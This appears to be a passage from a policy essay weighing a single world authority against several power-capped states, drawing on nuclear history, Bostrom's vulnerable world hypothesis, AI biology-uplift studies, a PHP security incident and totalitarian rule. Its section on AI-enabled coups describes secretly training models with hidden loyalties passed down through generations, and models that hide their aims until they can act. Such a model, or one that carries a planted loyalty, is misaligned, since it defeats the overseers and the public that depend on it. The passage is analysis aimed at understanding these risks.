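Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control.

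Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Soviet leaders also had little reason to trust a body without a veto, since most United Nations members then sided with the United States. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

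This is close to the commitment problem in the models of preventive war. The Soviet Union was the rising power in nuclear weapons, and Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority within weeks of Hiroshima. He could refuse the plan and expect to be in a stronger position in a few years. Truman could not credibly promise that the United States would give up its bombs once the Soviet Union had abandoned its programme.

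Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American monopoly on nuclear weapons while it lasted. He believed that a war between two nuclear powers could destroy civilisation, and that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could permanently prevent one. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he proposed that the United States and its friends form an alliance open to any country, press the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused.

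Russell's version of the proposal was closer to an ultimatum than to the preventive nuclear strikes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. He expected the Soviet Union to give way, but he thought a threat would fail unless the side making it was ready to carry it out. In a private 1948 letter, he judged that a war would be worth fighting even if it devastated Western Europe. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview and said he did not regret it. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

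Russell's argument has the same structure as the case for using a lead in AI to form a singleton. In both, one actor has a temporary advantage, the alternative to using it is a permanent and dangerous rivalry, and the chance will not come again. Russell's argument failed in practice for several reasons.

The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, with few aircraft able to deliver them. Monteiro does not count these years as a period with one great power, because the Soviet army was clearly superior on land across Europe and Asia. A nuclear war might have destroyed Soviet cities and still ended with Soviet troops in Paris. The monopoly did not prevent smaller challenges either. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the land routes to West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying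 in supplies.

Americans also had little desire for another war. Most of the army had gone home by 1947, and an unprovoked attack on a recent ally would have horrified much of the public. The government did not know how soon its nuclear monopoly would end. American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb most likely in about 1953, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the American project, tested one in August 1949.

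A lead in AI could differ on the most important of these points. The United States in 1946 had a new weapon but no quick way to use it to control other countries, whereas superintelligence might provide one. The reluctance to attack may apply more readily to AI. The United States let the Soviet Union catch up. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Two cases can't show that states will always hold back, but they count against models in which a state facing a large shift in power against it almost automatically attacks.

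### Deterrence and its near misses

In 1946 Russell would have accepted a high risk of a war that might have killed millions in order to prevent a nuclear war he feared would be worse. That nuclear war has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet test. A defender of caps would say this shows how much harm the pursuit of a singleton could do. Critics can answer that humanity has been lucky, and several incidents support them.

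The most dangerous crisis of the Cold War came in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later Russian accounts, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On the same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

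Other near misses began with false alarms rather than a deliberate challenge. In November 1979, a training program made screens at an American warning centre show a massive Soviet attack, and officers needed several minutes to establish that it wasn't real. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

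Critics can fairly blame such incidents on having independent powers, since a government without armed rivals has no need to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. But people also held back at the critical moment in these incidents, and governments learned from some of them. After the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and over the next decade they began to limit nuclear weapons by treaty. A capped world could keep improving in this way, though rivals would still have to agree to each improvement.

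Rendall and colleagues write that the failure of deterrence is a "statistical near-certainty" in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but we can infer little about that level from the years without nuclear war. At a constant yearly risk of 4%, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be only 4%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance is 46%, and at 0.1% it is 93%. Both of these lower figures fit the peaceful outcome fairly well, but a 1% yearly risk implies a 63% chance of nuclear war per century, while 0.1% implies a 10% chance. Also, only survivors can look back on the record, as with Bostrom's point about evolution.

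Nuclear weapons also make it harder to tell how the number of great powers affects war. Waltz gave two reasons for the peace between the superpowers: there were only two of them, and each could survive a nuclear attack and strike back. There have been at least two nuclear powers since August 1949, and scholars don't agree that any period since 1945 has had several great powers. So nobody can say how much of the peace came from having fewer great powers and how much came from nuclear weapons. If nuclear deterrence was the main cause, several equal powers might be able to coexist in a capped world, as long as AI doesn't make their deterrents useless.

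### Past limits on shares of power

No past system of several great powers had a permanent cap on each member's share of power. The hope of dominating the others, or the fear that another power would, led to many of their wars. Wars of that kind should be rarer under a cap that everyone trusts, so applying the historical statistics directly to a capped world may overstate its dangers.

The nearest precedent is probably the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which ended a race to build battleships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No country could have more than about 31% of the five navies' total, and the treaty also fixed each country's rank.

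For more than a decade the limits on battleships largely worked. Battleships were easy to count and took years to build, so if one country had cheated, the others would have had time to respond. The competition moved partly to cruisers, which the treaty limited only in size. A second agreement limited their number in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the fixed ranking and saw Japan's 18% share as an insult and a danger. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor five years later.

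## Dangerous technologies in a world of many actors

The Washington treaty could limit battleships because only a few governments could build them, and nobody could build one in secret. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if people invented something far more destructive that many actors could build in secret.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed and moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

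Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In the optimistic version, states survive by confiscating glass, raiding homes and executing offenders on the spot.

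The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
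- Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, particularly when national security is at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

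### Four kinds of vulnerability

If anyone could build a nuclear bomb able to destroy a city, that would be a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction is so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. No one person could end civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. A weapon that is harder to make can also create a Type-1 vulnerability if it does more harm. If five semi-skilled people could make a disease able to kill billions in a year's work, one such team would be enough to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

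In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have reason to do something devastating. Bostrom calls his example "safe first strike". From about the mid-1960s, neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, partly because submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, because it knew the other side did too.

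A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. The example is "worse global warming", in which the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the Earth. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing.

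Bostrom counts an accident as Type-0 only if the actors would have gone ahead even with good coordination. If they took the risk because they feared a rival would finish first, he counts it as Type-2a. Critics of caps can therefore blame rivalry for only some accidents, since a singleton might also cause Type-0 accidents.

### Four ways to stabilise the world

One response is to restrict technology. Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe.

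Another option is to change people's motives. This could help a great deal when only a few powers can do the damage. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the powers felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do. But changing motives does little about weapons that anyone can make. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

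Halving the number of people who want to devastate civilisation may reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to do it with a new technology. Suppose a million people have the motive, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between one and a million. Halving the million removes only 0.30 of the top range (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it cuts the risk by 0.30/6, or 5%. If the number needed is instead spread over the three ranges between a thousand and a million, the cut is 10%.

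The remaining responses are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, states could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. They might have to build the system in advance, because only hours might pass between a discovery and its first use.

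A global authority could prohibit every state from using a dangerous technology and send inspectors to check. Bostrom thinks policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but he says little about the drawbacks, such as how they could help despots, and he offers no overall verdict. The authority wouldn't have to govern anything else. For this argument, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough.

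### What a few capped powers could contain

A capped world with three or four powers could deal with easily made weapons much as a singleton would, because each power could police its own people without the others' permission. But the policing would have to cover everyone. Bostrom argues that if a single release of an engineered disease could kill billions, the world couldn't tolerate even one state that failed to control its citizens, even if the reason was respect for their privacy. If each government has an independent 99% chance of keeping its controls effective, the chance that all of them succeed is 97% with three governments but only 54% with sixty-one.

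A single global authority could fail in the same way. A world government that refused to watch its citizens closely would be less safe from this kind of weapon than three police states that did.

Policing at home doesn't protect powers from one another. Bostrom suspects it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states relied on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. A cap removes one motive for attack if it still binds the winner after the war, since an aggressor already at the cap couldn't keep what it conquered. But Bostrom thinks the main attraction of a nuclear first strike is relief from the fear of suffering one, and a limit on shares of power doesn't remove that fear.

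Suppose two powers have 100 missiles each. If one missile can destroy two of the enemy's, whoever fires first can destroy all 100 with 50 and keep the other 50. If it takes two missiles to destroy one, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 50 and has none left against the enemy's remaining 50. Each power starts with half the missiles, so both cases satisfy a 50% cap, although the first is far more dangerous.

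A third equal power makes a first strike harder. If three powers have 100 missiles each and one missile can destroy two, an attacker that disarms one rival has 50 left against the third power's 100, and disarming both would use up all its missiles. With *n* equal powers, an attacker can disarm all the others and still have missiles left only if each missile destroys more than *n* − 1 of theirs. More powers are safer than two in this respect, though the advantage shrinks or disappears if some of them attack together. A new technology could also reduce the advantage by letting each missile destroy more, for instance by revealing where submarines are.

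### The number of actors with access

For weapons that small actors can use, the number of actors with access matters more than the ceiling. Suppose each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses a yearly chance of 0.1% for each actor.

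| Actors with access | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 61 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

The same ceiling can allow very different levels of risk. Under a 40% ceiling, a world with three actors might have a total risk of 0.3% a year. A world with one actor holding 40% of all power and sixty holding 1% each would have a total risk of 5.9% a year if all of them had access. A stricter ceiling of 25%, with four equal powers, gives 0.4%.

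A cap limits the largest share of power but doesn't by itself give anyone else access to a technology. Access can also be wide without a cap, since one state could hold 90% of the world's power while thousands of laboratories could make a dangerous disease. A cap of 1% is a partial exception because it requires at least a hundred actors, but they might all lack a particular weapon.

The method used to cap power can change who has access. Of the methods Aarne and Petrie list, sharing the leading models gives more actors access, but limiting each state's computing capacity does not.

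Reducing access to a dangerous technology helps most while few actors have it. Cutting the number of actors from 100 to four lowers the yearly risk from 9.5% to 0.4%, but cutting it from 10,000 to 5,000 leaves the risk above 99%.

These figures assume that the risks are independent, so that one actor causing a catastrophe makes it no more or less likely that another will. In practice, a single crisis or a fault in widely used software could raise every actor's risk at once. If the risks coincided perfectly, the total for a hundred actors would be 0.1%, the same as for one. In a less extreme case, each of a hundred actors has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in one year out of ten and no chance in the other years. Each actor's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the average total is 6.3% instead of 9.5%. No pattern can raise the total above 10%, the sum of the hundred separate risks.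 So if 0.1% is right for each actor, assuming independence can greatly overstate the total but only slightly understate it.

A larger problem is that each actor's risk may depend on how many others there are. Rivals might frighten one another into carelessness, or they might keep watch on one another. The danger of war comes from pairs of actors, and four actors form six pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. If every pair added an independent risk of 0.01% a year, the added risk would be 0.06% a year for four actors and 39% for a hundred. The second figure is probably much too high, because most pairs would have little to fight about. The assumption that a small actor is as dangerous as a large one is also more plausible for an engineered disease than for an arsenal of missiles.

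### Whether defence can keep up

Better defences could lower every actor's chance of causing a catastrophe, however many actors there are. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for them in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), the essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology is mostly good and that delaying it does great harm, but he thinks AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. He proposes developing technology quickly while favouring the kinds that protect people, a programme he calls "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

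Buterin rejects the usual case for a singleton. Unchained quotes him objecting to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted island powers, which can be open and free because the sea protects them, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. If he is right, better defences would make a capped world safer and its members less likely to turn despotic.

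Optimists expect defences to improve alongside attacks. AI that finds a weakness can often help repair it. Defenders should also usually have more money and computing power than attackers, because most people don't want a catastrophe.

The main objection is that defenders have to succeed in every domain, while an attacker can choose the weakest one. Suppose there are ten domains, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases and drones, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of staying ahead in each. Their chance of staying ahead in all ten is about 60%. If the chance in each domain were 99%, the chance for all ten would be about 90%. If better AI strengthens all the defences together, the chance of staying ahead in all ten is higher than these figures.

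Defenders can also use several layers in one domain. If three independent layers each stop 90% of the attacks that reach them, only one attack in a thousand gets through. That may be enough against ordinary crime, but not against thousands of attempts at something that needs to succeed only once.

Bostrom also wants protective technology developed first. But he doubts it can solve the problem alone if good protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or if attack keeps its advantage even after technology has fully matured. A technology is called offence-dominant if it makes attacking easier or cheaper than defending. If that advantage lasted, the yearly risk would never fall below some minimum, and the cumulative risk would keep growing.

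Some defences also threaten other powers. Bostrom gives the example of hardened missile silos. A large number of silos can ensure that some missiles survive a surprise attack, but the same missiles might let their owner destroy the other side's forces first.

### AI and biology

Whether AI makes dangerous work easier for ordinary people is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' usual safety filters turned off.

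Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

AI may still have made a difference in the trial. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

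Small gains could multiply over a long project. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial provides little evidence of this, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was about 1.3, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

Hong and colleagues removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials and by separating and simplifying the tasks. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because AI models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

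Later work makes the result less reassuring. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Nobody knows how much the result would change if the trial were repeated with these models.

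AI already helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The gap could narrow as AI takes over more laboratory work.

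These studies mostly concern the number of people with access. They measure whether novices can do the work but don't measure how many would want to misuse that ability. They also leave out trained scientists, whom Bostrom's team of five could include, and who can recognise bad advice and may gain more from good advice.

### AI and software flaws

A clear recent test of defence came in October 2026, when the PHP Foundation fixed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, working with AI, showed that attackers could. The team told the foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October.

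Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the public release. This casts doubt on OpenAI's claim, reported by Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

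The mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow, but some attacks succeeded. One security company saw at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the American government, and found signs that the attackers had used AI tools. By 30 October, more than 22 million systems were still potentially exposed, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a related flaw that reopened the same route.

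Competing companies and a small foundation kept a secret for months and protected many of the most important systems without a world authority directing them, which should give defenders of caps some encouragement. But they were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean either that the defence worked or that the threat was exaggerated.

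The case doesn't generalize well to biology. Once engineers have written a software fix, they can copy it to millions of machines almost for free, and a victim can often restore a damaged system from a backup. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute, and deaths can't be reversed. Even for software, the foundation could offer the fix but couldn't make anyone install it, and the owners of many vulnerable systems still hadn't done so more than a week later.

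## The risks of a single global authority

A world authority could have ordered the owners of those vulnerable systems to install the fix. But it could be sure they would obey only if nobody could defy it, and then nobody could stop it from giving much worse orders. Bostrom acknowledges this danger in the same note in which he makes the case for a singleton. He writes that a single state can also turn bad, but that when a singleton does, the whole civilisation turns bad with it.

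Having several governments doesn't in itself make tyranny rarer. Suppose any government has a 20% chance of becoming tyrannical. Under one world government, there is a 20% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With three governments that have equal populations and independent risks, the chance that all three become tyrannical is 0.8%, but the chance that at least one does is 49%. On average, a fifth of humanity lives under tyranny in both cases.

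Bostrom points out that a badly governed state may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton has no outside world to correct it in these ways. Suppose a government has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming tyrannical, and a tyranny has a 1% chance per year of ending. In the long run, the government will be tyrannical about 9% of the time. If tyranny could never end, the chance of living under it would keep rising towards 100%.

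A permanent cap would also weaken some of these correctives. With three powers under a 40% ceiling, a tyranny keeps at least 20% of all power however badly it governs, and a neighbour already at the ceiling can't annex it. People could still emigrate or be influenced by the example of other countries, but these correctives don't always work. North Korea has kept its system for more than 75 years even though it borders a far richer country.

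### How totalitarian rule has ended

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life, including what people believe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why such governments have not lasted longer. Their own subjects rarely overthrew them. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while less committed leaders loosened the Soviet and Chinese systems after Stalin and Mao died. Comparing their countries with freer and richer ones helped weaken these leaders' faith in their own system.

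A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to fear or richer neighbours to envy. It would still have to replace its leaders when they died, but Caplan thought life-extending technology might postpone each succession, and better surveillance might expose doubters inside the ruling party before they could rise. Bostrom likewise thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton "perpetually stable".

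AI might solve the succession problem completely, because a ruler could leave behind AI systems that keep pursuing the same goals. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people who gained power through AI would probably use it to entrench themselves further.

Caplan had only a few regimes to study, nearly all from one century and none of them global. The Soviet leaders who loosened controls were insiders, and insiders might do the same in a world government. Nobody knows how far the Soviet leaders would have gone without a rival system to compare with their own.

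### Killing and famine

Governments with few checks on their power committed many of the worst atrocities in modern history. The totals below are approximate, and historians still dispute several of them.

| Episode | Deaths | How certain the total is |
|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State under Leopold II, 1885–1908 | perhaps 1–15 million | Very uncertain, because nobody had counted the population |
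| Soviet famine, 1931–1934 | about 5–9 million | Disputed, as is whether Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians |
| Soviet executions, 1937–1938 | about 680,000 | A count from police records, so the true number may be higher |
| Nazi murder of Europe's Jews, 1941–1945 | about 6 million | Well established |
| Famine during China's Great Leap Forward, 1959–1961 | about 15–45 million | Heavily disputed |
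| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | about 1.5–2 million | Fairly well established, out of nearly 8 million people |

The Chinese famine shows how concentrated power can turn a mistake into a catastrophe. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests because they feared punishment for admitting failure, and the state took grain based on those reports. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics, and many of the famine's deaths came afterwards.

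The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and elections give the government a reason to act. But Sen also pointed out that India, which has avoided substantial famine since independence, had a much higher ordinary death rate than China for decades. Over time, poverty and poor health care killed more people in India than famine killed in China.

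The effects of concentrated power in this history can't be fully separated from those of ideology, poverty and war. Many dictators killed comparatively few people. Someone who favours a singleton could also blame some of the deaths on rivalry between states. Stalin forced rapid industrialisation on the Soviet Union partly because he feared foreign attack, and kept exporting grain during the famine to pay for machinery.

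### Ruling without people

Even the most brutal of these rulers needed soldiers who would fire, officials who would carry out orders and workers who would keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI that surpasses the best human experts could end that dependence and let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve much less against a government staffed by AI, and a ruler who took power in a coup could eventually replace even the people who had helped.

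The head of an AI company could use a slower method and secretly order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next until an army bought models that contained it. If AI had already replaced the company's engineers, no other person would need to know. Researchers have built experimental models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act.

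A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military systems. Forethought calculates that if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain by 2030, one company might then run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. Plotters may not need to defeat a whole army, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army did not intervene.

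A successful coup against a world government would give its leader control of the whole world. In a capped world, a coup leader could take no more than one actor's share of power as long as the cap held. But with more governments, a coup is more likely to succeed somewhere. If each of four governments had an independent 5% chance of falling to an AI-enabled coup, the chance that at least one would fall would be about 19%. Military rivalry increases the risk by pressing governments to automate their armies before they have adequate safeguards.

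People could lose their influence without any coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human work and judgement, that need disappears, and organisations that keep people involved lose out to those that don't. Because competition drives this process, it is a stronger objection to a capped world than to a single global authority. A single authority could keep people in charge even if that made it less efficient, although nobody outside could make it do so.

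In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) doubts that automation will end rulers' dependence on their subordinates. The post summarises an article that Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable officials, who might overthrow them, and loyal but mediocre ones, who govern badly. AI might let them avoid this choice, but they would still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain the systems. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who installed and overthrew emperors. The engineers could delay a warning or change what the ruler sees, and the ruler wouldn't understand their work well enough to notice.

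There is some evidence that officials can resist automated supervision. A Chinese system called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

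Most autocracies can't build the best AI themselves, so they also depend on foreign suppliers. In June 2026, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A single global authority would have no foreign supplier that could cut off its access.

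The engineers may not be a lasting obstacle either. Gunitsky limits the argument to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects AI systems to run themselves soon. If they do, a ruler could manage without the engineers.

### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

A ruler who needed nobody might still treat people well. In the forum post in favour of concentrating control over superintelligence, the author estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person controls a loyal superintelligence for as long as he or she wishes.

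The argument is that the fight for power corrupts people and that secure power would improve them. Past rulers feared losing power, which could mean torture and death for them and their families, and their advisers lied to them. Treating their subjects better would also have left them with less money or fewer soldiers. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could get an honest answer to any question, and would be so rich that making everyone else rich would cost almost nothing. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, so even a weak wish to help might be enough for such a ruler to treat others well. The ruler would also have centuries to reflect and hear criticism, which the author expects would make people kinder.

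The examples from history are mostly of greed and ignorance. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years, and he killed himself in disgrace. An honest and competent AI adviser would have foreseen the disaster.

But some atrocities had little practical purpose, and good advice doesn't help when a ruler wants the atrocity itself. The Nazis used trains, guards and fuel in the middle of a war to murder people who posed no military threat and whose labour they could have used.

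In a debate published in 2026, the post's opponent argues that rulers behave worse as the gap in power between them and their subjects grows. Leopold II ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch and treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. A ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still be dangerous to them. American settlers, for example, had little use for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land. A ruler with resources to spare might also prefer creating new beings to looking after existing ones.

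Another risk is that people who would rule monstrously may be more likely to gain power. If 1% of people would rule this way, and each is ten times as likely as other people to end up in control, the chance of a monstrous ruler is 9%. If they are thirty times as likely, it is 23%. The post accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful and gives this as one reason for considering obedient superintelligence unsafe.

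Psychological experiments offer some support to each side. DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that feeling powerful led people who cared strongly about being moral to take less from a shared pool, and led others to take more. Power seemed to strengthen whatever character people already had. But no experiment gives participants anything close to the power of a world ruler, and the post's author admits that this evidence is indirect.

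Comfort might also stop a ruler from improving. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, but a superintelligence could keep a ruler endlessly distracted. An honest adviser may not help, because a ruler may not want one. The opponent expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, and then to become so self-important that other people seem less real to them. The post's author replies that such a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked.

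Centuries of reflection are less reassuring if some decisions can't be reversed. Suppose that each year a ruler has a chance *g* of making an irreversible good decision about the future and a chance *b* of making an irreversible bad one. When both chances are small, the future eventually turns out well with probability

*g* / (*g* + *b*)

Waiting longer doesn't change this result. For the future to turn out well 90% of the time, the good decision has to be nine times as likely each year as the bad one.

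Neither side wants anyone to build obedient superintelligence or defends a world of a few equal powers. The opponent wants control of AI to be widely shared, and warns that if several rulers compete, the ones who spend least on ordinary people will probably win. A cap would limit what these rulers could win, but it would not make any of them treat people kindly.

### Mistakes that no one can correct

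A well-meaning authority could still fail because it misunderstands the people it governs. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of training AI as if the world did not react to it. In its hypothetical example, several AI systems book restaurant tables. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure seats for its users, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Supposedly full restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has done its job.

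Trivedi and colleagues show that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour. A world authority that planned for billions of people would face the same problem on a much larger scale. It could make people more predictable by stopping them from adapting, but it would have to control much more of their lives. The paper uses "singleton" to mean a model of AI as a single optimiser acting on a passive world, so its criticism applies to Bostrom's singletons only if they govern as if the world were passive.

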